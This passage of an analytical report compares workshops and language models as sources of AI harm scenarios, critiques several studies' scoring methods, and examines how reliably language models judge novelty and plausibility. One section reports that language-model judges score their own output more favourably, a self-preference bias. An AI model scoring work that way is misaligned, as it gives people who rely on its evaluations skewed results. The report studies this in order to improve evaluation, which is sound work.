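The best of 40 is therefore only 0.53 standard deviations better than the best of 12. If the model's scenarios are worse on average by about half a standard deviation, its advantage disappears. That is a gap of 0.4 points on a scale where scenarios have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Doubling the model's list to 80 would raise its best scenario by only 0.27 standard deviations, and the judges would have to read twice as many of its scenarios.

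The spread of quality matters as well. If both methods have the same average but the model's scenarios vary three-quarters as much as the workshop's, the model's best will average 0.75 × 2.16 = 1.62 workshop standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the workshop's 1.63. A model that mostly returns competent versions of familiar concerns could easily have a spread this narrow. A method that produces some nonsense and some brilliant scenarios may therefore beat a steadier one, even though the nonsense lowers its average.

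Real lists also violate the independence assumption, because ten versions of one harm give a method only one chance at an exceptional scenario. If the model's 40 entries contain 22 distinct scenarios and the workshop's 12 contain 10, the expected gap between their best scenarios falls from 0.53 to 0.37 standard deviations. The bell curve is also a guess. If a few harm scenarios are far better than a bell curve predicts, a long list is worth more than these figures suggest.

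Rating errors also inflate the top scores on a list. The judges probably overrated the highest-scoring scenario somewhat, and this inflation tends to be larger on a longer list. If a panel of five has a reliability of 0.68, only about 68% of a top scenario's lead over the average is likely to be real. The best of 40 would then be 1.47 standard deviations above the average instead of 2.16, and the best of 12 would be 1.11 instead of 1.63. Before the managers compare the two methods' best scenarios, they should have new judges rate the top few from each list and use only the new scores.

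### What a count of security threats can show

Computer security researchers compare methods for listing the ways an attacker could harm a system, a task much like the hospital's. In *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification*, Opdahl and Sindre (2009) had students use two such methods. An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal, such as stealing patient records, and branches into the ways to reach it. A misuse case starts with a diagram of what the system's legitimate users do and adds hostile people and their actions. In two experiments, students found more threats with attack trees.

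Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. Attack trees again yielded more threats, so the earlier result is less likely to be peculiar to students. These counts are good evidence that attack trees help people write down more threats under the conditions of the experiments, which is useful for a team whose main problem is getting started.

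The counts do not show that the additional threats were original, serious or even possible. An attack tree also encourages people to divide an attack into branches, so the size of its lead over misuse cases can depend on whether researchers count each branch as a separate threat. Some readers have nevertheless treated the counts as a measure of quality. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites both papers as finding that attack trees allow "better analysis" than misuse cases.

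Karpati and colleagues also found that the two methods revealed different kinds of threat, and concluded that the methods complement each other. Misuse cases tended to reveal threats from earlier stages of a system's development. A team that dropped misuse cases because of their lower total would miss some of those threats.

Other security studies report more than the total number of threats found. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, had 57 master's students use STRIDE, a method that checks a system for six types of threat, including tampering and denial of service. They measured how many valid threats the students found per hour, how many incorrect threats they reported and how many threats they missed. The hospital can use its judges' ratings to calculate the first two measures, but it can't calculate the third because it has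 no complete list of harms. Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues compared students' threats with experts' and reported that the students found most of the experts' threats, as well as additional ones. This overlap is more informative than two separate totals for an organisation deciding whether to use a second method.

### The hospital's tally

For the ratings, the editor kept scenarios separate if their causes, steps or victims differed. This left 27 from the model and 15 from the workshop, with three on both lists. That rule separates scenarios too finely for counting, because the same failure in four clinics would count four times. The managers therefore count scenarios as one if a single change to the agent or the booking system would prevent them all. They then count how many reach 3 for both originality and plausibility, using the lower plausibility threshold for catastrophes.

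| | Model | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 40 | 12 |
| Distinct scenarios | 22 | 10 |
| Scenarios that meet both standards | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, found by this method alone | 2 | 1 |

The model produced more than three times as many ideas as the workshop, but its lead in good scenarios is only five to four. Three of the good scenarios are on both lists, so the two methods together found six. Only the workshop came up with the interpreter who misses a moved appointment. The other two scenarios, the cancelled kidney clinics and the three hospitals whose agents pass difficult patients to one another, came only from the model.

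The managers should not read much into a lead of one. The kidney clinic scenario scored exactly 3 on both scales, so if one judge had been slightly harsher, the methods would have tied at four good scenarios each, including one unique scenario each. The managers have also tried each method only once, and another workshop with different nurses or another run of the same prompt could change every number in the table. To compare workshops in general with models in general, they would need several of each, as when Girotra and colleagues had 11 groups use each method.

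The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many good scenarios both methods missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake from how many marked fish they catch again. The workshop found three of the model's five good scenarios, or 60%. If it found 60% of all good scenarios, its four would imply a total of 4/0.6, or about 6.7. The two methods found six between them, so the hospital would be missing fewer than one. This estimate is almost certainly too low, because some harms are easier to think of than others and both methods will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

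Staff time can matter more than a difference of one good scenario. If preparing and rating each scenario takes 20 minutes in total, the model's 27 scenarios take nine hours, or 1 hour 48 minutes for each of the five good ones. The workshop's 15 take five hours, or 1 hour 15 minutes for each of its four good ones. The workshop's list takes less time per good scenario because a larger share of its scenarios are good.

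Including the time spent producing the scenarios reverses the order. If eight people spent three hours in the workshop, the workshop's total rises to 29 hours, or 7 hours 15 minutes per good scenario. If somebody spent an hour prompting the model, the model's total is ten hours, or two hours per good scenario. A hospital that has already held the workshop would gain two more good scenarios from about ten hours' work by adding the model. A hospital that started with the model would need about 29 hours to gain one more from a workshop. That may still be worthwhile if people in the workshop find a harm that depends on how the hospital's own staff work, like the missing interpreter.

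## What studies of AI harm scenarios have found

Three studies from 2026 made real comparisons like the one between the hospital's two made-up lists. Govers and colleagues gave some workshop teams an AI tool and compared the risks they identified with those identified by unaided teams. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues) compared risks identified by simulated participants with risks identified by people. Zhou and colleagues tested whether simulated stakeholders come up with more novel risks when they pass ideas along a network.

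| | Govers and colleagues | Fröhling and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 5 per entry, from a pool of 90 | 170 for simulated participants' risks, 120 others for people's risks, 7 for both | 5 |
| Novelty scale | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3, converted to 1 to 5 |
| Judges blind to the source? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

The three studies are not independent. Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs co-authored all of them. Each team tested a tool it had built, and Zhou and colleagues reused risks from Govers and colleagues' workshops.

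Most entries the judges rated were a line or two long, shorter than a harm scenario. One of the simulated participants' risks, about an app for assisted dying, was "Ethical decay spreads widely through societies", which would weaken social cohesion and lead to unrest. The entry includes no explanation of how the app would cause any of this. Because the judges had few steps to check, plausibility scores in these studies mostly reflect whether a harm sounds possible.

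### Who the judges were

All three teams recruited judges through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Govers and colleagues call their 90 judges experts. To qualify, a person had to use AI at least three times a week and work in law or AI engineering. The judges also had to pass attention and comprehension checks.

These criteria don't guarantee much expertise. A property lawyer who drafts letters with a chatbot would qualify without having read about AI harms. An AI engineer can probably tell whether a chatbot could behave in a certain way, but may not know which harms researchers have already described. The screening is therefore better for choosing judges of plausibility than judges of originality, and "quasi-experts" would be a more accurate name for them.

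The criteria suited one of the study's two AI systems even less well, because it monitors kidney patients and helps to allocate transplants, yet the judges didn't need any clinical knowledge. The AI tool improved few of the scores for this system, and Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI helps less where deep expertise matters. Another possible explanation is that the judges couldn't tell a sound kidney risk from an unsound one, in which case they would have given both teams similar scores even if one team's risks were much better.

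Fröhling and colleagues screened their two large panels for relevant expertise, experience with AI and familiarity with risk assessment. They recruited managers, designers, developers and lawyers, and added health professionals for the two health-related systems. Zhou and colleagues required a professional background in assessing the ethics of AI, which is the best preparation for judging originality. But they had only five judges and reported no measure of agreement, so readers can't tell how much the scores depend on one person's opinion.

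Govers and colleagues reported Kendall's W values from 0.69 to 0.85, which for five judges means an average rank correlation of about 0.61 to 0.81. They don't break these values down by scale, so it is unclear how well the judges agreed about novelty.

Govers and colleagues don't say whether their judges rated the entries blind. Their tool marked its own notes with special symbols and instructed the model to end each risk with a category such as "Malicious Uses". If these marks were still there when the judges read the entries, the judges could have identified the AI's contributions.

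### More risks, but hardly more original ones

The main part of Govers and colleagues' study was ten workshops with 54 people. Six teams discussed a companion chatbot called Salieri, and four discussed the kidney system. Half the teams had a tool based on GPT-4.1 in their online whiteboard. It could give hints, suggest risks, sort notes into groups and look up past incidents. Teams used it mostly when they ran out of ideas or time, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. The study therefore compares teams with and without AI help, rather than people's ideas with a model's.

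The judges' average scores for the risks were:

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Probability (1 to 7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Specific to this use of AI (1 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty (1 to 3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
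| Number of risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |

Govers and colleagues report that chatbot teams with the tool listed 48% more impacts (242 versus 163), but that count includes benefits and ways to reduce risks. They listed only 20% more risks. For the kidney system, the paper reports 22% more impacts, but its own totals of 138 and 98 give an increase of 41%, and the 22% matches only the increase in benefits.

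Teams with the tool produced 10% more risks for the kidney system than unaided teams, but they also had more members, 14 in total against 11. Per person, they produced fewer risks, 3.3 against 3.8. For the chatbot, the teams were nearly the same size, and those with the tool produced 6.4 risks per person against 5.7 for the unaided teams.

The tool's clearest benefit was that judges found the chatbot risks more plausible. Novelty ratings differed by only 0.03 points, though the reported margins of error leave room for a true difference of about 0.2 points in either direction. The rating method may also have hidden a difference, because the scale had only three points, from mundane to imaginative, and judges had no list of known harms to compare the risks with.

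A bigger problem is that each combination of brainstorming method and AI help had only one workshop, so the chatbot comparison is between three teams with the tool and three without. If one of the teams with the tool included an unusually inventive person, the tool would seem more helpful than it was. The statistical analysis adjusted for the brainstorming method, but Govers and colleagues describe no adjustment for the team, so the hundreds of ratings from only six teams could make the result look more certain than it is.

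Teams with the tool listed more impacts, with the same average uniqueness. Govers and colleagues argue that these teams therefore had more diverse ideas, but that doesn't follow. The uniqueness question asked whether an impact was specific to this use of AI, so a team could keep the same average by writing one specific risk ten times.

### Longer chains of consequences

Some teams used a Futures Wheel, which should lead people away from obvious harms. The judges' scores for each ring of the wheel don't show this:

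| Ring | Chatbot, plausibility | Chatbot, novelty | Kidney system, plausibility | Kidney system, novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.69 | 1.83 | 3.79 | 1.93 |
| Second | 3.55 | 1.71 | 3.68 | 1.89 |
| Third | 3.32 | 1.80 | 2.72 | 1.84 |

Plausibility fell with each ring, while novelty stayed level or fell slightly. The 2.72 is especially uncertain because the kidney system had very few third-ring risks, but the direction is the same for both systems.

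Plausibility naturally falls as chains get longer, but the flat novelty scores are more surprising. One reason could be that long chains tend to end in the same harms, such as worse mental health or loss of trust. Judges who read only the end of a chain would see a familiar harm and miss an unusual route to it. They might also find the harm implausible because they didn't know how it came about. A study of Futures Wheels should therefore show judges the whole chain.

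These scores weaken the result of a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which 40 young chatbot users worked in 11 teams. Each team began a Futures Wheel by reading a list of risks, which came from AI practitioners for five teams and from the simulated network for six. Both groups averaged 5.2 risks in the first ring. The teams with the network's list averaged 8.7 in the second ring and 7.2 in the third, while the teams with the practitioners' list averaged 5.2 in both.

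Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network's list helped people think more deeply, but they only counted and categorised the risks, without having judges rate them. If risks in the outer rings are generally less plausible and no more novel, having more of them is less of an advantage than it appears from the totals.

Empathy Mapping's risks scored highest on both scales for the chatbot, averaging 4.03 for plausibility and 1.90 for novelty. But for the kidney system, its novelty score was only 1.66, lower than for any ring of the Futures Wheel. There were too few workshops to conclude that one method is generally better.

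### When each source has its own judges

Fröhling and colleagues looked for systemic risks, which spread through society instead of affecting only individual users. They chose four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app for assisted dying. They gave each of six copies of GPT-4.1 mini an attitude towards AI, ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic. Each copy, or "agent", worked through three rings of a Futures Wheel without seeing the others' answers.

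For comparison, 84 people, half experts and half laypeople, did the same exercise individually, and 36 of them could ask an AI for help. Without that help, the experts produced 7 to 17 different risks per AI use case, and the laypeople produced 14 to 20. The agents' lists contained 25 to 32.

A panel of 170 experts rated the risks proposed by agents, and a separate panel of 120 rated 89 risks proposed by people. Fröhling and colleagues give the number of risks proposed by agents as both 103 and 110. Their breakdown suggests that the first panel rated 110 and classed 103 of them as systemic.

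Judges rated novelty from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed that a risk was "not heard before". The agents' averages ranged from 2.64 for the chatbot to 2.99 for the griefbot, all slightly below the middle of the scale, so their judges did not, on the whole, find the risks new. The agents' risks seemed fairly plausible, with averages from 3.73 to 3.81. People's risks mostly averaged between 1 and 2.3 for novelty and originality, but their judges considered them more likely and more severe.

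The higher novelty scores for agents' risks may reflect a difference between the panels rather than greater originality, because nobody on either large panel rated both agents' and people's risks. If the 120 judges who rated people's risks had read more about AI harms than the 170 who rated agents' risks, they would have recognised more of the risks and given them lower novelty scores, even if the two lists were equally original.

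The panels were large enough for individual judges' harshness to mostly cancel out, but their make-up differed somewhat, which size doesn't correct. Developers made up 27% of the first panel and 19% of the second, while health professionals made up 8% and 13%. Another possible distortion could instead hide a real gap, because judges who compare each risk with the others they have just read will tend to give middling scores to any list.

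Fröhling and colleagues could have avoided the problem by giving all 290 judges a mixture of both kinds of risk. If they had needed separate panels, both panels could have rated the same 10 risks, and the difference in those scores would have shown how much harsher one panel was.

Blinding kept the judges from knowing the source, but each large panel still saw only one kind of list, and the lists still differed in style. Fröhling and colleagues note that the agents wrote in managerial language about concerns such as compliance costs, while laypeople wrote bluntly that people could die. Part of the gap in novelty may come from this difference in wording.

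The share of systemic risks is also hard to interpret. The experts classed 93% of the agents' risks as systemic, compared with as few as 12% of the risks written by one group of people. The agents' instructions for the third ring included a definition of systemic consequences adapted from an EU code of practice, and the judges could see a definition of systemic risk while they rated. The 93% therefore partly measures how well the agents followed instructions.

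Seven specialists, whom the researchers call domain leaders, rated both kinds of risk without being told the source. This is a better design, but only two or three of them covered each use of AI. They had also just spent 45 to 90 minutes in an interview sorting and discussing the agents' risks, so they could probably tell those risks from the unfamiliar ones in the survey.

The leaders' interview comments may be more useful than their scores. They considered only about 75% of the agents' risks systemic and explained why they rejected others. One pointed out that data breaches happen with any AI. Another doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse. These are objections to plausibility, yet the large panel's averages of 3.73 or more barely reflect them. The leaders may have known more than the panel, or having to explain their judgments may have made them stricter.

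They also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. In one, a child tells the toy about being abused, but the information never reaches a school or the police. In another, children grieve when a company stops supporting a toy they have become attached to. Both are closer to harm scenarios than most of the agents' entries, because each describes an event and explains why it would hurt somebody.

### Novelty scores that depend on a match

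Zhou and colleagues report that a network of simulated stakeholders raised novelty compared with a single prompt to a language model. On a five-point scale, the single prompt scored 2.32, simulated stakeholders without a network scored 2.98, and the best network scored 3.48. In the best network, stakeholders recommended other stakeholders, who then joined. This network consisted of close-knit groups with a few links between them, and the program gave priority to risks from the stakeholders who connected the groups.

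The judges used a three-point scale, which Zhou and colleagues converted to five points. If they stretched the scale evenly, the original difference was a little under 0.6 points. The 3.48 is the highest novelty score among 28 versions of the network, some of which did worse than the single prompt. Choosing the best of so many versions tends to exaggerate the gain, and Zhou and colleagues give no margins of error for the averages.

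Most of the improvement seems to have come from adding stakeholders. With the same network design and ranking rule but only the original five stakeholders, novelty was 2.36, about the same as for the single prompt. With the added stakeholders but random links, it was 3.22. Using the designed network instead of random links added only another 0.26 points.

A more serious problem is that the five judges appear to have rated only the practitioners' risks. Each generated risk seems to have been given the scores of the practitioners' risk it matched. The evaluation used only the 44% of practitioners' risks that matched a generated one, and the appendix describes no separate rating for generated risks without a match.

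A generated risk gets a novelty score only if it matches one a practitioner had already written. Suppose a network produces four risks. Three match practitioners' risks with novelty scores of 2, 3 and 4, and the fourth is a harm that no practitioner thought of. The network's average is 3, the same as it would be without the fourth risk. A method could find 50 harms that nobody had ever described without raising its average.

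The reported gain therefore suggests only that the network reproduced more of the practitioners' imaginative risks, while a single prompt reproduced more of their ordinary ones. That could be useful, but it isn't evidence that the network found harms people overlook. To test that, judges would have to rate the generated risks directly, including those that matched none of the practitioners' risks.

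The matching also needed blinding, because whoever accepts or rejects a match decides which scores a method receives. Zhou and colleagues checked the matches by hand but don't say whether the checkers knew which method had produced each risk.

The practitioners' list may not have been purely human either. Zhou and colleagues describe eight workshops that began with a blank slate and cite Govers and colleagues as the source. But Govers and colleagues held only five chatbot workshops without an AI tool. If all eight come from that study, at least three of the teams were able to ask a language model for risks, and some of the matches could be between two models' suggestions.

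Judges who have no list of known harms can rate a familiar harm as novel. In Zhou and colleagues' study, judges had no such list, and over-reliance on a chatbot received the top novelty score. Fröhling and colleagues use almost the same risk as their example of a well-documented harm. The two papers share two authors and appeared in the same year, so new discoveries in between probably don't explain the difference.

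### Experts' grades in security research

Security researchers had experts grade the output of competing methods years before these studies. In *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, Labunets (2016) compared methods by having people apply them to a realistic case and asking industry specialists to assess the quality of the results. The specialists used written guidelines, and the thesis reports how many threats people found at each level of quality as well as the total.

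*An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 28 master's students used two methods: CORAS, which represents risks in diagrams, and SREP, which relies on text. The students found threats more effectively with CORAS, but SREP was slightly better for working out what security a system needs.

Diagrams showed no advantage over a different text-based method. In *An experiment on comparing textual vs visual industrial methods* (2014), 29 master's students applied both CORAS and SecRAM, a method from air traffic management, to an electricity network. The two methods did equally well on the number of specific threats and protective measures the students identified. The first experiment alone might have led the researchers to credit diagrams in general with an advantage that depended on the rival method or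 the task.

Students preferred the diagrams both times, even when their results were no better, so participants' opinions of a method may not reliably show how useful it was. In Govers and colleagues' chatbot workshops, people with the AI tool rated their confidence in assessing risks at 3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.03 for people without it. The risks they identified were hardly more novel, so greater confidence does not show that a team has found something new.

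In security research, Labunets found that catalogues of known threats can affect how well a method works, and compared professionals who had a catalogue but no security expertise with security experts who had no catalogue. *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) continued this work in experiments with 15 experts and 18 novices. A study of harm scenarios could use the same comparison to find out whether a workshop's success comes from its participants or from the list of risks they were given.

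These experiments are only a partial precedent. A security threat has a target and an attacker, and specialists have years of experience with similar attacks. That makes a threat to an electricity network easier to grade than the possible effects of griefbots on a society that has hardly used them.

### What the three AI studies support together

Language models can add risks to a list without making it seem less plausible. Teams using Govers and colleagues' tool listed more risks for both systems than unaided teams did, and judges rated those risks at least as plausible. Fröhling and colleagues' agents also produced more risks than unaided people, and the risks' average plausibility scores were above the midpoint of the scale. These ratings, however, are of short written entries. In Si and colleagues' study, AI-generated research ideas scored well on paper, but their scores fell sharply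 after researchers carried them out.

The three studies are compatible with either a modest gain in originality from AI or no gain. Govers and colleagues rated both groups' risks through the same process and found almost no difference, but they had few teams and used a coarse scale. The other two studies report higher novelty, but one used different judges for each source, and the other could score only risks that practitioners had also listed. In all three, novelty ratings depended on what the judges knew. None of the studies shows that a model found a harm nobody had described.

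Two studies seem to disagree about whether people or AI identify more systemic risks. Govers and colleagues observed that people's risks were more systemic and long-term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could do. Fröhling and colleagues found that agents produced far more systemic risks than people did. The instructions probably explain the difference, since the first tool's instructions were to give one specific, actionable risk in under ten words, and the second's were to give consequences that affect society at large. A new prompt could reverse either result, so neither shows how people and AI differ in general.

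The case for using both people and models is stronger. Zhou and colleagues' systems generated no match for more than half of the practitioners' risks. In Fröhling and colleagues' study, the leaders quickly added harms that the agents had missed, but also came across risks they hadn't considered in that way before. A hospital that relied on a model alone would probably miss harms that people with the right experience would mention within an hour.

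Still, two groups of people would also miss many of each other's ideas. If a second workshop of nurses and clerks would add as many good scenarios as the model does, the model's main advantage is its lower cost. Researchers could test this by comparing the overlap between two workshops with the overlap between a workshop and a model.

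## Using language models as judges

One judge can rate the hospital's 39 scenarios in about 20 minutes. Suppose ten hospitals with the same scheduling agent pool their lists and have 2,000 scenarios, 200 from workshops and 1,800 from a language model. At half a minute each, one judge would need almost 17 hours to give every scenario a single score, and a panel of five would need 83 hours in total. A second language model could score them all overnight. Researchers who generate thousands of scenarios therefore often use a language model as a judge, and several recent studies test how well such scores match people's.

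### Workers and a model rate workplace risks

La Malfa and colleagues had both workers and a language model rate their workplace scenarios. The 45 workers rated ten scenarios each, but people in the same occupation rated the same ten, so their ratings cover only 100 of the 8,356 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated all 8,356 on the same five-point scales.

| Scale | Workers | Model |
|---|---|---|
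| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the job task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Actionability | 3.62 | 3.37 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The two columns cover different sets of scenarios, since the workers' scores come from ten occupations and the model's from 209. That could explain a small gap, such as the one for actionability, but it is unlikely to explain the 1.72-point gap for rarity.

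The averages also show that the model distinguished little between scenarios. If it gave whole-number scores, an average of 4.81 means that at least 81% of the scenarios got a 5 for plausibility, and an average of 1.28 means that at least 72% got a 1 for rarity. The plausibility scores would therefore give hospitals little help in choosing which 50 scenarios to read first.

### Had the model seen these harms before?

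La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model gave low originality scores because it has processed vast amounts of text and recognised familiar patterns in the scenarios. This may well be right, because all the scenarios came from a single prompt to a small model, GPT-4o mini, and such prompts tend to return common concerns.

Other explanations fit the same averages. The workers may have compared each scenario with what they knew from their own jobs, and an AI agent's mistakes would be unfamiliar to many of them. Their averages of 2.96 and 3.00 are also almost exactly at the middle of the scale, which people tend to choose when they have no basis for an answer. The model may have followed a rule of thumb that whatever sounds likely must be common, which would produce high plausibility and low rarity ratings without any memory of similar texts.

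A study of poetry gives reason to doubt that such scores reflect recognition. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, had two models rate poems for "innovativeness", defined as being unlike other poems the model had seen, and for "similarity", its opposite. Poems that scored high on one scale should have scored low on the other, but poems from a leading magazine got the highest averages on both. GPT-4o gave them 3.49 for innovativeness and 3.41 for similarity, against 1.64 and 2.13 for poems from an amateur forum. Both scores seem to have followed the poem's overall quality. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may distinguish the two scales, but a low originality score is weak evidence that a model has seen the idea before.

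Researchers could test whether recognition drives the scores by having the model rate two sets of equally ordinary incidents, one widely reported before its training data ends and one reported only afterwards. If recognition matters, the earlier incidents should score lower. If both sets average about 1.8, the model is applying a general idea of what is ordinary. Including a few scenarios that specialists consider new would show whether the model ever gives a 4 or a 5.

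### From five points to three bands

To check the model's scores, La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 370 of the scenarios again. The two models rarely gave exactly the same score. But when the researchers grouped the five-point scores into positive, neutral and negative, the models gave matching ratings for 98.9% of the scenarios on plausibility and 98.1% on connection to the task.

Wider bands can make two models agree often even if their scores rarely matched on the original scale. If one model gives every scenario a 5 and the other gives every scenario a 4, they never match on the five-point scale but always match on three bands, because 4 and 5 fall in the same band. Yet neither model's scores distinguish strong scenarios from weak ones. Chance agreement is also high when nearly all scenarios fall in one band. Two models that each put a random 99% of the scenarios in the positive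 band would match about 98% of the time.

The 98.9% figure therefore shows that both models rated almost every scenario plausible, but it isn't evidence that they would pick out the same doubtful ones. The main text reports the figure for plausibility and connection to the task but not for originality, where the model and the workers differed most. The check also compares only the two models, so it can't show that either agrees with the workers.

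### The same ideas under different instructions

A language-model judge that was too strict could still compare two methods fairly if it was equally strict with both. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge novelty that consistently. They collected research papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and used a model to find the passages where reviewers praised or disputed each paper's originality. They kept 154 accepted papers that were rated in the top tenth of their research area and whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They also kept 145 rejected papers that met the opposite conditions.

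Sternlicht and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, write 154 more ideas, given only the name of a research area. They assumed that each of these was less novel than the top paper they paired it with. Six models judged the pairs from abstracts with the experimental results removed. Each model gave six verdicts per pair, three with the ideas in each order, and the idea with more votes won.

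The researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time. In one version of the instructions, they told the model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. In another, they left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. GPT-5.4's accuracy differed by 52.6 percentage points between the two versions, and its verdict differed on 55.8% of the pairs. With the second wording, it chose the top paper less than half the time. The two questions are not quite equivalent, since the first hints at what counts as the right answer, but a researcher could reasonably have chosen either.

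The usual remedies did little. Giving the models related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. One model correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, then dismissed it after reading separate papers on each concept. Reducing reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes raised it. When the researchers rewrote every idea in one format to rule out differences in style, the verdicts became even less stable.

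Sternlicht and colleagues also compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, which is close to what the hospitals want to do. Changing the instructions reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average. It moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points, enough to take it from 60% to 31%.

### An expert on 30 difficult pairs

The accuracy figures depend on the assumption that the model-written ideas were less novel. To check this, Sternlicht and colleagues gave 30 pairs to a computer science professor, in shuffled order and without revealing who had written what. Claude Opus 4.6, their best language-model judge at comparing pairs, had got 25 of these wrong and the other five, included as controls, right.

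The professor chose the validated novel idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the model-written ideas novel. Someone guessing would choose correctly in all 30 about once in a billion attempts. The work took roughly five hours, or ten minutes a pair, compared with the half-minute the hospital allows for each scenario.

This is good evidence that the language-model judge was wrong on those 25 pairs. But the researchers chose the pairs mainly for the model's mistakes, so the figures of 100% for the expert and 17% for the model don't show how often experts and the model are right in general. The evidence also comes from only one person, who may have recognised some of the accepted papers or their writing style.

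### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on judgments closer to AI harm. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written on problems such as how an AI system might attack the safeguards around it. Four researchers independently rated each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

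Even these researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues analysed the recordings and found that 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about whether a technique would work, 21% from different views of what matters in a proposal, 17% from misreading the proposal, and 9% from not knowing about earlier work.

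The test was limited to 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers would choose the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, using only researchers who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Because there were so few pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing but clearly below the researchers.

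Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. It was the only model tested that improved with more reasoning both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers.

Two weaknesses explain some of the models' errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but the result matters because a comparison of generation methods uses only pairs of this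 second kind.

The test measures how well models judge the overall quality of research proposals, not the plausibility of a harm. But its results undermine the assumption that a model good at mathematics or programming will also share experts' judgment.

### Where models did better

The main result of the poetry study was more encouraging. Sawicki and colleagues used 30 poems from the magazine *Poetry*, 30 from lesser magazines and 30 from an amateur forum where nobody had praised them. Following Amabile's idea of relative judgment, they had the models rank the poems in sets of 15, with five from each source. Claude 3 Opus's quality rankings correlated at 0.87 with the standing of the source. In an earlier study of the same poems, the best correlation from non-expert people was 0.38, and their quality ratings correlated negatively with the source's standing.

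The models had an easier task than a panel of harm experts would. Each set mixed poems from a leading magazine with poems that no one had liked, so the differences were large. The poems were also at least nine years old, and the models' training data may have included some of them, along with where they appeared. No poets took part, so the study shows that models can sort poems by source, but not that they agree with an expert panel. It does support having a model rank small sets instead of scoring items alone, since GPT-4o reached only 0.62 when it classified one poem at a time.

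Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a language model to simulate the public's ratings of AI harm scenarios. They needed scores for far more rewritten scenarios than people could read, so they adjusted the model's instructions until its scores followed human ones. They developed the instructions on 234 scenarios that members of the public had rated, then tested them against 109 people's ratings of 18 other scenarios, which covered political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. The model's scores correlated with people's at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude (how many people a harm affects) and 0.62 for plausibility.

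Individual people hardly agreed with one another (average reliability was 0.07 in the larger set). The model could still follow their average because roughly 36 people rated each of the 18 scenarios, so much of their random disagreement cancelled out. But with only 18 scenarios, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.84. The study also had no originality scale, and it compared the model with public judgments of plausibility, which can differ from what could happen.

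Barnett and colleagues then repeated the scoring with two Claude models. These gave consistently lower scores than the first model, OpenAI's o3-mini, but the change in score when a new policy was added to the scenario did not differ significantly. A cutoff such as "at least 3 for plausibility" therefore can't simply be applied from one model to another, though comparisons within one model's scores may be more reliable.

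### Models that favour their own writing

Language models tend to score their own output more favourably than other text, a bias called self-preference. La Malfa and colleagues cite a 2024 study of this bias by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng as their reason for choosing a Google model to judge scenarios written by an OpenAI one. Their second judge, GPT-4o, came from the same family as the generator, so it offered less protection against the bias. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research proposals, also uses a judge that wrote none of the proposals.

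Self-preference matters little when one model wrote every scenario, because it raises all the scores together. When a study compares a workshop's scenarios with a model's, the bias raises only the model's scores. Rewriting every scenario with the model that later judges them could also reintroduce the bias, even for the workshop's scenarios.

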